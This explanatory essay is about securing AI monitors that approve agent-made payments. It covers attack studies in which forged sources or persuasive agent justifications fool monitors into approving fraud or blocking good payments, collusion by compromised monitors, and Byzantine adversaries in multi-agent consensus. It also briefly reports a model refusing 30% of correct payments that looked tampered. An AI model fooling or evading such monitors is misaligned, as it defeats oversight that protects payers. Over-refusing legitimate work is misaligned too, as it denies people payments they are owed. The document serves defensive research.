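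Giving some monitors more weight doesn't fix the vote. Each monitor belongs to five of the nine fail-prone sets, so however the company distributes the weight, the sets contain 5/9 of the total on average, and at least one contains 5/9 or more. To stop a fraud, the threshold has to be above that set's weight. But if the same monitors reject a good payment, the others have at most 4/9 of the weight and can't reach the threshold.

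Counting the failures that could explain the approvals doesn't work either. Failures of model A and the invoice could explain the five approvals of the fraud, so to block the fraud, the company would have to require approvals that no two failures could explain. But failures of models B and C could explain the good payment's four approvals, so this rule would block that payment too. The list rules out a joint failure of B and C because it allows only one model to fail at a time.

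Which monitors approve a payment can matter more than how many do. Three approvals are enough if they come from three different models reading three different sources, but the five approvals in the table are not enough. On larger grids, this rule can lose its advantage over an ordinary majority vote. With four models and four sources, the same two failures affect only seven of the sixteen monitors, so an ordinary majority works.

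### The pilot

Zanolini tested whether real monitors fail in this pattern. The test paired each of four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with each of three sources, giving twelve monitors that checked synthetic payments to fictional suppliers. Every monitor saw its one source, the user's request, the proposed payment and a free-text justification from the paying agent. An attacker could tamper with a source, which affected only the four monitors that read it, or with the justification, which all twelve read.

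Zanolini pre-registered the hypotheses and success criteria for both the pilot and a later confirmation study. In the pilot, each attack aimed either to get a fraudulent payment approved or to get a correct one blocked, and Zanolini repeated it on 20 payments. A monitor counted as fooled if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of them. The sets of monitors fooled by each of the 108 combinations of attack and goal formed the measured list of fail-prone sets.

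The pilot failed its main test. Two of the measured sets together contained all twelve monitors, so no rule based on this list could stop every fraud and pass every good payment. Under the pre-registered plan, this result cancelled the larger follow-up study. The set-based rule also stopped no more fraud than the best vote count, mainly because that vote count already stopped nearly all of it.

### False approvals and false blocks

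The results looked quite different when Zanolini separated the attacks by goal. The sets of monitors fooled into approving a fraud were exactly the three groups of four that shared a source. The sets fooled into blocking a correct payment were much larger, with eight to ten monitors spread across all three sources. The two sets that together covered the whole panel were both of this second type, so they could block a correct payment but could not get a fraud approved.

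A faulty server in a distributed system may return anything, so it can cause errors in either direction, whereas a fooled monitor may be easy to push in only one. Only a bad payment can be falsely approved, and only a good one can be falsely blocked, so any given payment risks just one of these errors. A developer can therefore keep two lists, one for each error, of the sets of monitors that could be fooled together. Some rule for combining the monitors' verdicts can then avoid both errors as long as no set from the first list and set from the second together contain every monitor. Earlier work on distributed systems established this condition, and Zanolini applied it to AI monitors and measured the two lists.

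A developer can build the approval rule from the false-approval list alone and then check how often the rule blocks good payments. If each false-approval set contains only monitors that read the same source, the rule can simply require approval from at least two monitors that read different sources.

Part of the finding about false approvals follows from the design, because a forged invoice can only mislead monitors that read the invoice. The more informative result is that tampering with the justification, which every monitor read, almost never got a fraud approved. It did so in one of 4,320 verdicts in the pilot, although the pilot's attacker was weak at getting frauds approved.

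### Two sources against twelve votes

The confirmation study tested this interpretation on new payments with a stronger attacker, covering 6,560 test cases and 111,752 verdicts. The pattern of false approvals held, as Zanolini had predicted. The sets were again the three groups of readers, and in 99.9% of the fraud cases every fooled monitor belonged to a single group.

The table compares approval rules on attacks that Zanolini had not used to tune them. For each type of rule that needed tuning, Zanolini picked the version that blocked the fewest correct payments in training while approving at most 1% of frauds.

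| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve approve | 0% | 99.3% |
| Majority (at least 7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| At least 5 of 12 | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Set-based, one model and one source may fail | 0% | 20.6% |
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Plain vote counts do badly because of how many monitors an attack can fool. Forging one source can get a fraudulent payment four approvals, so a safe threshold is at least five. But the strongest blocking attacks fool eight to ten monitors, which leaves a good payment with two to four approvals. Weighting the votes helps because it gives less influence to the monitors that blocked most readily.

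The set-based rule from the nine-monitor example also blocked far more payments than the two-source rule. It refused many good payments because it guarded against a whole model family approving frauds, which never happened in these tests. A fail-prone list that is too cautious makes the rule refuse good payments, just as a threshold that is too high does.

The difference between 7.4% and 0.9% was one of the pre-registered predictions, and its 95% interval runs from 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points. Zanolini also ran four tests, each time tuning the rules without attacks aimed at one of the four families and then testing them on those attacks. The difference shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points, and in three of the four tests it fell below the 5 points that Zanolini had set in advance as a worthwhile gain. These rates also describe a mixture of ordinary payments and many attacked ones, so they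 don't predict how often a company's own payments would be blocked.

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can choose the attack that works best against it. When Zanolini simulated this choice among the existing attacks, none of the three rules approved a fraudulent payment, but the two-source rule blocked 10% of correct payments, the weighted vote blocked 60%, and the majority rule blocked all of them.

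### The worst-case test

Another pre-registered prediction failed. Zanolini had expected that no false-approval set and false-block set would together contain all twelve monitors. One attack fooled ten monitors into blocking good payments. The other two both read the invoice, so a forged invoice could make them approve a fraud. When only those two approve, an aggregation rule therefore can't distinguish a good payment from a bad one.

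Zanolini had decided in advance to treat this outcome as a negative main empirical result, and reported it as one. No approval rule for these twelve monitors can withstand every attack in the study.

This result is compatible with the rule blocking only 0.9% of correct payments, because the worst-case test treats a monitor as completely lost if an attack fools it at least half the time. Under the attack that broke the condition, six of the eight monitors reading the vendor record and the portal were fooled only 50% to 65% of the time. If each of the six still independently approved 40% of good payments, at least one would approve a good payment 95% of the time and provide the second source. The negative result shows the risk from a better attacker, whose more reliable attack would eliminate these remaining approvals.

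### A check that cannot be persuaded

The confirmation study also included a thirteenth monitor, a fixed program that compared the payment's fields with the company's vendor record. Persuasive text has no effect on it, but a forged vendor record can still fool it. Under the attack that left only two invoice readers, this program also approved the payment, providing a second source, so the condition held for every measured attack. On this panel, which Zanolini had pre-registered as a secondary test, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote-counting rule.

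Under the two-source rule, once the invoice readers had approved the payment, approval from a single monitor that read the vendor record was enough for it to go through. In a plain majority vote, one extra monitor among thirteen would have made little difference.

One fixed program does not guarantee that good payments will pass under stronger attacks. If an attacker persuaded every language model to block a good payment, only the program would approve it, and one approval could not be enough because someone might have forged the vendor record. With two fixed programs reading separate sources, good payments would pass even if every language model refused. If the attacker could also forge one record, the system would need three programs reading three independent records, so that two would still approve.

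At that point the language models would be unnecessary, and Zanolini accepts this for payments whose sources are all structured records. But an invoice may arrive as an email and a portal is a web page, so something has to read them. A fixed comparison also can't judge whether a payment that matches every record is a duplicate, or whether a message or a contract clause is appropriate. In those cases it can check only the facts in a structured record.

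A simpler protection against false blocks is to hide the agent's justification from the monitors. In a pre-registered test with the justification hidden, no attack that relied on it fooled any monitor on as many as half of the payments, and no model wrongly blocked more than 6.7%. This shows that the weakness came from letting the monitors read the justification, but it doesn't show that the models had become more resistant. Hiding the justification loses little for payments, because the request and the records contain everything the check needs.

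### How few approvals are enough

The two-source rule requires only two approvals from twelve monitors, so it is weak against monitors that are compromised rather than fooled. Two colluding monitors with different sources can approve any payment, whereas approving one by majority vote among nine monitors would need five colluders if the honest monitors never err. A developer who thinks monitors might collude has to add the groups that could do so to the false-approval list, and the simple two-source rule then no longer applies.

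Honest mistakes can also defeat the rule. Suppose each monitor approves 5% of frauds by mistake, independently of the others. If a forged invoice has fooled the four monitors that read it, one mistaken approval among the other eight is enough to pass the fraud, and the chance of at least one is 34%. Adding more monitors to each source would raise that chance.

Before the attacks began, none of Zanolini's monitors approved any of 20 obvious frauds. This was partly because Zanolini had changed their instructions, and recorded the change, before collecting any attack data. With the original wording, one Llama monitor had approved 6 of the 20.

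Requiring two approvers from outside any single source gives more protection. In the example with a 5% error rate, it would reduce the chance of a false approval from 34% to about 6%. In the confirmation study, this stricter rule approved no frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. Zanolini had predicted that the share blocked would be at most two percentage points higher than under the simpler rule, so this prediction also failed.

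### Tests on frontier models

Zanolini later ran a sample of the pilot's test cases on larger models. These tests were not pre-registered and reused attacks written for the small models, so they are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon approved frauds only when someone had replaced the facts in the source they read. Attacks through the justification, which had worked well on the small models, never made these three models block a correct payment. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, blocked 45% of correct payments under the same attacks, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

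Attacks written for Opus produced no false approvals in 640 verdicts and 11 false blocks in another 640. All 11 came from a single test in which the invoice looked tampered with. In a follow-up, Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice looked this way, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. Such caution may be sensible. It affects only the readers of the suspicious record, so the two-source rule can still approve the payment using the other two records, whereas a unanimity rule would block it.

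On a panel of Opus and Astra monitors, majority voting and the two-source rule both made no errors, so the test couldn't show which was better. On a panel of three DeepSeek monitors, the best rules that approved no frauds still blocked 34.5% of correct payments, because one attack could persuade all three monitors to block. Counting sources therefore helps most when some but not all monitors are easy to persuade to block. This may well be true of panels that combine cheap models with a few stronger ones.

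### Where the result may not hold

All of these measurements come from one researcher and one type of synthetic task. The small models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and Zanolini spent only about $76 searching for attacks on Opus. A better-funded attacker might find one that works.

The two-source rule depends most on the finding that persuasion doesn't produce false approvals, which may not be true of other tasks. Zanolini cites research by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which persuasive text got harmful actions past monitors of coding agents, including monitors it had not been written for. If one text can persuade monitors that read different sources to approve, their agreement no longer shows that the records agree. Payments suit separate checks because each monitor can compare an account number with a record. Monitors often can't check the safety of a code change this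 way.

The monitors also check only whether a payment matches the request and the records. If an attacker has taken over an employee's account and requests a payment to a real supplier, every detail may be correct and every monitor may approve. Preventing this requires other controls, such as authenticating the requester or having a second person authorise the payment.

### When two sources are really one

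The rule also fails if the sources are not independent. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) measures independence by the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to authorise an action. If a system needs approval from three of its five reviewers, and three of the five rely on the same out-of-date data, one fault can affect all the approvals needed, so the measure is 1. If three reviewers must all approve and their evidence is fully separate, the measure is 3.

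Adding reviewers without raising the threshold can't improve the score, because the three who share the data can still approve a payment by themselves. Raising the threshold from three to four approvals would increase the score to 2 if the remaining reviewers had separate evidence, but it would also make it easier to wrongly block a legitimate payment. Replacing the shared data with separate records avoids that trade-off.

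The score is only as accurate as the list of possible faults used to compute it. Two reviewers that query separate interfaces appear to have two sources, but they have only one if both interfaces draw on the same database. In the payment example, the vendor record and the supplier's portal would count as a single source if the company automatically copied the bank details in the vendor record from the portal. Discovering a shared origin can lower the score but never raise it, so the true number of independent sources may be smaller than the developer thinks. The measure also considers only which reviewers a fault could reach, though some of them might notice the error. He and Yu support the measure with proofs and simulations rather than tests on language models.

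### Signed verdicts and the program that counts them

Payment still depends on the gateway, the program that applies the rule and releases the money, however well the monitors divide the sources. The signatures on the verdicts only let the gateway confirm which monitor sent each one.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), an earlier design for AI agents that change cloud systems, would also work for payments. It divides the gateway's work between two programs. An aggregator collects the monitors' votes and passes them to an execution gate, which recounts them before acting. Each monitor signs a record that contains its vote, its identity, a fingerprint of the exact action and evidence, and a number that identifies the current state of the system. The table shows what happens if the aggregator is faulty or corrupt.

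| What the aggregator does | What happens at the gate |
|---|---|
| Invents or alters a vote | The signature doesn't match |
| Uses approvals given to another action | The fingerprint doesn't match |
| Reuses approvals from an earlier time | The state number is out of date |
| Picks a more lenient panel | The gate selects the panel again and finds a different one |
| Leaves out a rejection | A required signed vote is missing |
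| Sends nothing | The action doesn't happen |

The aggregator can therefore still block a good action, but a miscount can no longer get a bad one approved.

Signatures don't make the votes more accurate. On test cases drawn from 500 synthetic changes to cloud systems, He and Yu's full panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% when the agent that proposed a change reviewed it alone. A panel of copies of one model approved 21.0%. The improvement came from using different models with different roles, along with vetoes and weighted votes. When He and Yu simulated fully correlated errors, the complete system's rate rose to 8.4%, with every signature still valid. All the monitors also receive the evidence the proposing agent collected, so forged evidence could lead to a set of validly signed approvals.

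He and Yu assume that the gate runs on a trusted machine, that the signing keys are safe and that nobody has tampered with the list of monitors. Someone who controls the gate can ignore the votes. But because the signed votes and the rule are on record, an auditor with the same inputs can repeat the count and show that the gate acted without enough approvals, though this may come too late to recover the money.

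Checking the vote count before the payment would require a second program that the first one doesn't control. The company's bank, for example, could verify the signed votes itself and release the money only if its own count also showed approval. A fraudulent payment would then have to get past both programs, but either one could block a legitimate payment.

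## Agreement among AI agents without a leader

If a second program recounts the votes, the payment still depends on two programs. The agents can instead decide among themselves, exchanging messages until all the honest ones hold the same answer, so that no single program counts the votes for everyone. This is difficult because a dishonest agent can send conflicting messages to different agents.

### The Byzantine generals

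Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described this as a problem about generals. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals can't be sure of reaching agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". If lieutenant 2 is lying, lieutenant 1 must attack. Lieutenant 1 would see the same messages if the commander were the traitor and had sent two different orders, so he has to attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander told him to. When the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants can therefore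 end up doing opposite things.

Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The three lieutenants tell one another what order they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two copies of the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same result.

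Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains why the limit also applies to larger groups. If 3f participants could tolerate f traitors, three generals could solve the three-general problem by each simulating f participants, but that problem has no solution. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine members.

A vote with a trustworthy counter needs 2f + 1 monitors to withstand f corrupt ones. If honest monitors never err, a group of nine can withstand four corrupt members when it has such a counter, but only two when the monitors have to reach agreement by themselves.

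Signatures can remove this penalty. If the commander signs his orders, lieutenant 2 can't invent one. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2021) includes the result that, with signatures and reliable delivery, loyal lieutenants can agree on an order however many traitors there are, though tolerating f traitors takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages. Nine monitors could then share their signed votes, count the same list and again withstand four corrupt members.

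On a network with unpredictable delays, the 3f + 1 limit applies again, even with signatures. A participant can wait for only n − f replies, because f Byzantine members may never answer. But the f missing members may instead be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies that arrived are Byzantine. The other n − 2f replies are honest, and they outnumber the Byzantine ones only if n is greater than 3f.

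### What a leader adds and what removing it costs

In many practical protocols, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it, which requires little communication. In *HotStuff* (2018), a well-known protocol of this kind, the amount of communication grows only in proportion to the size of the group as long as the leader works properly.

A faulty leader can't force through an answer that the others reject, but it can waste a round. A group with f faulty members may have to try f + 1 leaders. The group may also replace good leaders because, as *Every Bit Counts in Consensus* (2023) points out, a slow leader looks the same as a faulty one.

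The leader also chooses which answer the group votes on. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) gives an example with seven agents, each of which votes for the leader's answer if its own is no better. A leader with the fourth-best answer gets four votes and wins. The choice of leader can therefore decide the result even when the leader is honest.

Without a leader, each agent usually writes to every other agent. Among nine agents, that takes 72 messages a round, compared with 16 when a leader sends a proposal and collects replies. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, the number of messages in any protocol must grow with the square of the number of faults the group tolerates. *HotStuff* also needs a quadratic number of messages when one leader after another fails. A group whose members all write to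 each other sends a quadratic number in every round, and if the members are language models, each one also has to read and judge what the others wrote.

### Trusting the most confident agent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose a leaderless protocol called CP-WBFT, which weights answers by confidence. It works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and reports its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.
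2. Each agent looks at its neighbours, the agents it exchanges messages with, and adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident.
3. The answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence wins. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Because the protocol averages confidence instead of adding it up, a majority doesn't protect the right answer. If six agents report 0.95 for the right answer and one reports 1.0 for a wrong answer, the wrong answer wins. In a fully connected group, the other six will already have adopted it in step 2.

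Zheng and colleagues reported good results with six Byzantine agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit. In a fully connected group, average accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 70% to 90%. The six Byzantine agents were copies of a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and weren't trying to deceive anyone. The seventh agent was GPT-4o mini. The team also picked the ten questions for each task so that strong models would do well and weak ones badly. The result doesn't contradict the 3f + 1 limit, which concerns the worst that f participants can do.

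In another version, a probe estimated confidence from the model's internal activations, and accuracy rose from 14% to 100%. An agent can't raise this confidence estimate just by claiming to be sure. But in a network of independent agents, each agent's own operator would probably have to run the probe.

### Separate evaluators

Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, leaves the scoring to agents that didn't write the answers:

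1. Worker agents answer the question without seeing one another's work.
2. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores, and each combines them with a geometric median, which limits the influence of extreme scores.
4. Each evaluator sends the user the answer with the highest combined score.

The design assumes that messages are signed and arrive within a known time, and that the broadcast method stops an agent from sending different versions of a message to different evaluators.

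Jo and Park tested the system's resistance to corruption on one example question with ten workers and eight honest evaluators. One worker's answer contained advertisements and altered numbers. They then added evaluators that gave this answer full marks and every other answer zero. With six such evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer. With seven, it chose the corrupted one, although eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

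An ordinary median of the total scores would still have chosen the best answer with seven colluders. The honest evaluators gave the best answer between 66 and 100 points in total and the corrupted one between 0 and 39, so the medians would have been 66 and 39. The geometric median works on all five criteria at once. It probably failed because seven colluders with identical scores all pull in the same direction, while honest evaluators who disagree about the criteria partly cancel one another out.

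The honest evaluators were also far from perfect. One wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, higher than two correct answers, which scored 80.4 and 55.6. A Byzantine worker that submitted a plausible wrong answer, instead of one full of advertisements, might have needed much less help.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64 for a system whose leader needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for one whose leader needs a majority. This comparison puts the leader-based systems at a disadvantage, because it assumes that the leader always proposes the lowest-ranked answer that could still win. In a simulation where the Byzantine leaders always came first, each additional Byzantine leader slowed the leader-based systems, while DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many there were.

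### Each agent scores its neighbours

In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent judges its neighbours' answers for itself and ignores any confidence they report. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, describe these steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each answer it receives, after working through the problem itself.
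4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It drops the three neighbours' answers with the lowest scores and reads the other three. If it had scored its own answer 0.15, it would have dropped only the one it scored 0.1.

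Each agent makes one model call at the start and two in each round, one to score all the answers and one to revise its own. With n agents and T rounds, the total is n(1 + 2T) calls. Seven agents need 49 calls for three rounds and 91 for the six rounds that Lee and colleagues used, compared with seven calls for a simple vote.

### The condition on the network

Dropping messages can split a group. Suppose the agents form two clusters and no agent has more than F neighbours in the other cluster. Each agent might then drop every message from the other cluster, and the two clusters could settle on different answers.

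To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside it. When r is F + 1, that agent still hears from at least one neighbour outside its group after dropping F messages. They also assume that no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours.

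A fully connected network of n agents is r-robust for r up to n/2, rounded up. With seven agents, the network is 4-robust, which allows F = 3. Lee and colleagues also use a sparser network that is just as robust with 18 links instead of 21.

Classical filters for numerical values need more links between agents. Each agent discards extreme values at both ends and averages the rest. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) shows that (2F + 1)-robustness guarantees agreement, while some networks that are only 2F-robust fail to reach it. Under this guarantee, seven fully connected agents can tolerate one Byzantine neighbour each, and tolerating three requires 13 agents.

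SAC needs only a weaker condition because it guarantees less. Lee and colleagues prove that information can still spread after the filtering, and that a reliable agent never keeps an answer that it scores below all the reliable agents' answers. They don't prove that the agents will agree or that their scores will be right.

### How the seven agents did

The main tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The strong agents used GPT-4o mini and the weak ones GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 mathematics problems, while on 30 commonsense questions the strong agents used GPT-5 and the weak ones GPT-4o. F was 3 because the weak agents also count as Byzantine when they are wrong.

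The table gives results for fully connected groups. Average accuracy is the share of individual answers that were right, measured before and after the exchange. The last column shows how often a majority vote of the six honest agents was right at the end.

| Test and method | All seven agents | Strong agents | Weak agents | Honest majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, CP-WBFT | 52.7% → 42.3% | 81% → 50% | 23% → 49% | 49.0% |
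| Mathematics, SAC | 53.7% → 54.1% | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% | 78.0% |
| Commonsense, CP-WBFT | 69.0% → 14.3% | 85% → 17% | 72% → 17% | 16.7% |
| Commonsense, SAC | 69.5% → 69.5% | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% | 83.3% |

SAC clearly did better, and the results on two sparser networks were similar. But the attack favored SAC, because the adversary reported a confidence of 1.0, which CP-WBFT relies on and SAC ignores. The adversary's answers also came from a weak model responding to an unrelated question, so an agent that checks answers will easily spot them. None of the tests included an adversary that argued for a plausible wrong solution.

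SAC also did more to prevent harm than to improve answers. On the mathematics problems, the honest majority ended at 78%, while a single strong agent had started at 81%. Small open-weight models gained more on another set of mathematics problems, where their strong agents started at 68% and the honest majority reached 74.6%.

A test with newer models shows the drawbacks more clearly. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries worked on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. Before the exchange, all four copies were right on every problem, so a simple majority vote among the seven would have been right every time. After six rounds of SAC, the group was right on 93.3% of the problems and had used up to 13 times as many model calls. With CP-WBFT, accuracy fell to 10%.

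### Groups that never settle

All these designs assume that honest agents can agree once bad messages have little influence. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with an easy task. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on any whole number that one of them had started with, and no agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. The agents could see every proposal and had 50 rounds to agree.

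Only 41.6% of 600 runs without an adversary ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Just mentioning that Byzantine agents (attackers) might exist lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Most failures were stalls, in which the group ran out of time without deciding. Adding Byzantine agents led to more stalls but rarely to a wrong result. In the payment example, a stall would be a false block. No money would go to a fraudster, but an attacker who only wants to stop good payments may need to corrupt just one agent.

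Those were small models, but newer ones can also fail to agree. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave groups of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models staffing problems in which each agent held a different fact. In the harder problem, two facts described the same contract in different units, and another contract was later cancelled. When six agents could explain their estimates to one another for ten rounds, they ended up both accurate and in close agreement in 38.3% of runs. Claude Sonnet groups did so in all 40 of their runs and GPT-5.6 Sol groups in only 5, although Sol groups succeeded in all 40 runs of an easier problem. The agents knew that the group's decision would be the median of their estimates, but nobody had told them to agree. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) also found large differences between models, and most open models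 reached consensus less often than people did.

### Adding a classical filter

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar number game to 15 honest agents, all copies of a small Llama model. Fifteen honest agents should be able to tolerate seven Byzantine ones, since 15 + 7 equals 3 × 7 + 1. But the theorem guarantees only that some procedure can reach agreement, and language models may not find it by talking.

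The remedy was a short program that removed the f lowest and f highest numbers before each agent saw the proposals. With f = 1, for example, it would reduce 2, 20, 21, 22 and 48 to 20, 21 and 22. In one set of trials, f stayed at 6 while the true number of Byzantine agents varied.

| Byzantine agents | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
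| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the difference is large. The filter helped even without an adversary, probably because the remaining numbers were closer together. It also kept working when there were more Byzantine agents than the theory allows, because these agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers by design. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary who proposed numbers inside the honest range could evade it.

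When the answer is a single number, a program could run the whole classical procedure without the models. Written answers have no lowest or highest value, so a filter needs scores to rank them. In SAC, the agents themselves provide those scores.

### Guessing F and checking answers

Someone has to choose F without knowing how many agents will fail. If it is too low, bad answers get through. Setting it too high did no harm in the number game because the honest proposals were similar. With written answers, though, an agent that ignores three of its six neighbours may miss the only one that noticed an error. A higher F also requires more links between agents. And the estimate is meaningless if anyone can join the network, because one attacker could run dozens of agents.

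Most of these tests also used questions whose answers an agent could check by solving the problem itself. But an agent that can't tell whether a code change is safe may give a harmful one a high score, and the filter will keep it.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Agents that share a blind spot tend to score answers alike. The four strong agents in each of the SAC tests were copies of one model. If all four make the same mistake, each will probably give the other three high scores and a weak agent with the right answer a low one, so the filter removes the right answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which an overconfident agent rejects correct neighbours and stays wrong.

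A group of agents can be accurate without agreeing, or agree on a wrong answer. On Gao's harder problem, 30.0% of the groups that exchanged explanations had an accurate median while their members still disagreed. Among groups that exchanged only numbers, 15.4% agreed on a wrong answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found premature consensus in 1,913 records of agents working together, and answers that kept switching or stayed split in 834. In 1,053 of the records, agents treated one another's agreement as evidence instead of checking the answer.

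He and Yu, who designed the signed-vote system for cloud changes, include such mistakes in the fault count. In *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), they consider agents that follow every rule and sign every message correctly but approve a bad action together. Besides the f Byzantine agents, their model allows for e honest ones that may endorse the same bad action and u that may fail to support a good one, for example because they time out. If an action needs q approvals out of N, a bad one fails for certain only if q is greater than f + e, and a good one passes for certain only if q is no more than N − f − u. A suitable q exists only if

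N > 2f + e + u.

With nine agents, one of them Byzantine, and e and u both equal to 3, the only safe threshold is five. If e rises to 4, no threshold works. Four agents can easily make the same error, since all nine of Kohli's judges sometimes gave the same wrong label.

### Reading off the answer

Even when all the agents agree, each holds its own copy of the answer, and someone has to act on one of them, which still takes an aggregation step. In the SAC tests, the researchers took a majority of the final answers. Gao's groups used the median, and DecentLLMs sends the user a reply from every evaluator.

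Counting signatures is easier to secure than a leader or a model that reads drafts. If at most f agents are Byzantine, an answer with f + 1 valid signatures from different agents has the support of at least one honest agent. If all the honest agents agree, that answer must be the group's answer. The gateway and the bank can each check the signatures without reading the discussion.

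## Choosing deciders by lot and in stages, as Venice did

An attacker who knows who will make a decision can target those people or models. Drawing the deciders by lot at the last moment removes that advantage. Venice chose its head of state, the Doge, this way from 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797.

### The ten steps

The electorate was the Great Council, an assembly of noblemen, excluding members under thirty. This left about 480 men in 1268. The procedure used lots to shrink the group and votes to enlarge it again (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007, *Electing the Doge of Venice*; Molinari, 2019, *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*).

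| Step | What happened | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lots picked 30 members of the Great Council | |
| 2 | Lots reduced the 30 to 9 | |
| 3 | The 9 elected 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lots reduced the 40 to 12 | |
| 5 | The 12 elected 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lots reduced the 25 to 9 | |
| 7 | The 9 elected 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lots reduced the 45 to 11 | |
| 9 | The 11 elected 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | The 41 elected the Doge | 25 of 41 |

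No committee could include two members of the same family. The electors stayed shut in a wing of the palace, with the windows boarded up, until they had chosen. The first nine steps took three days on average, though in 1618 the whole process took a month.

Venice arrived at this system by trial and error. From 1178, the Council named four men, who chose forty electors, who elected the Doge by simple majority. After a tie in 1229, Venice added a forty-first elector. It began alternating lots with votes in 1268.

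### What the lots did to factions

Mowbray and Gollmann analysed a contest between two factions that each vote as a bloc. This is a simplification, but according to Molinari the Venetian nobility did have two main camps, the old houses and the new. The table uses their formula for a large electorate to compare the Venetian procedure with a simple majority vote and with drawing a single ballot from an urn.

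| Faction's share of voters | Wins by simple majority | Wins by the Venetian procedure | Wins by a single random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| 40% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 93% | 80% |

The draw of nine men in step 2 largely determines whether a faction wins. A faction with seven of the nine seats controls every later vote and wins, and one with fewer than three loses. Its chance of winning rises from about 20% with three seats to 80% with six. Later rounds have less and less effect, and two more rounds would have made almost no difference.

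Three of the nine could also block the election of the next committee, so the majority had to bargain with them. In an electorate of 480, a minority of 138 was more likely than not to gain this blocking power at some stage.

Whether the Venetian procedure resists corruption better than a simple majority vote depends on how many voters the attacker controls. A corrupt 20% can never win a majority vote against a united opposition, but it wins 7% of the time under the Venetian procedure. A corrupt 60% always wins a majority vote, but wins only two thirds of the time under the Venetian procedure. Mowbray and Gollmann think the second case matters for computers, because a single security flaw may affect most of the machines in a group. A one-in-three chance of failure is a useful deterrent if a failed attempt harms the attacker, but it is poor protection for one large payment.

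### What the procedure did not prevent

The same families stayed in power because lots were drawn only among people who were eligible. The 75 Doges elected under these rules had only 44 surnames, and 70 of them came from families that already sat on the Great Council in 1297.

Power did pass less often within a family. Two of the 75 Doges from 1268 on were brothers of their predecessor, whereas seven of the 43 Doges before then came from the previous Doge's family. But the lots can't explain most of this change, because by 1268 no such succession had occurred since the mid-eleventh century, when Venice stopped letting Doges appoint a co-regent.

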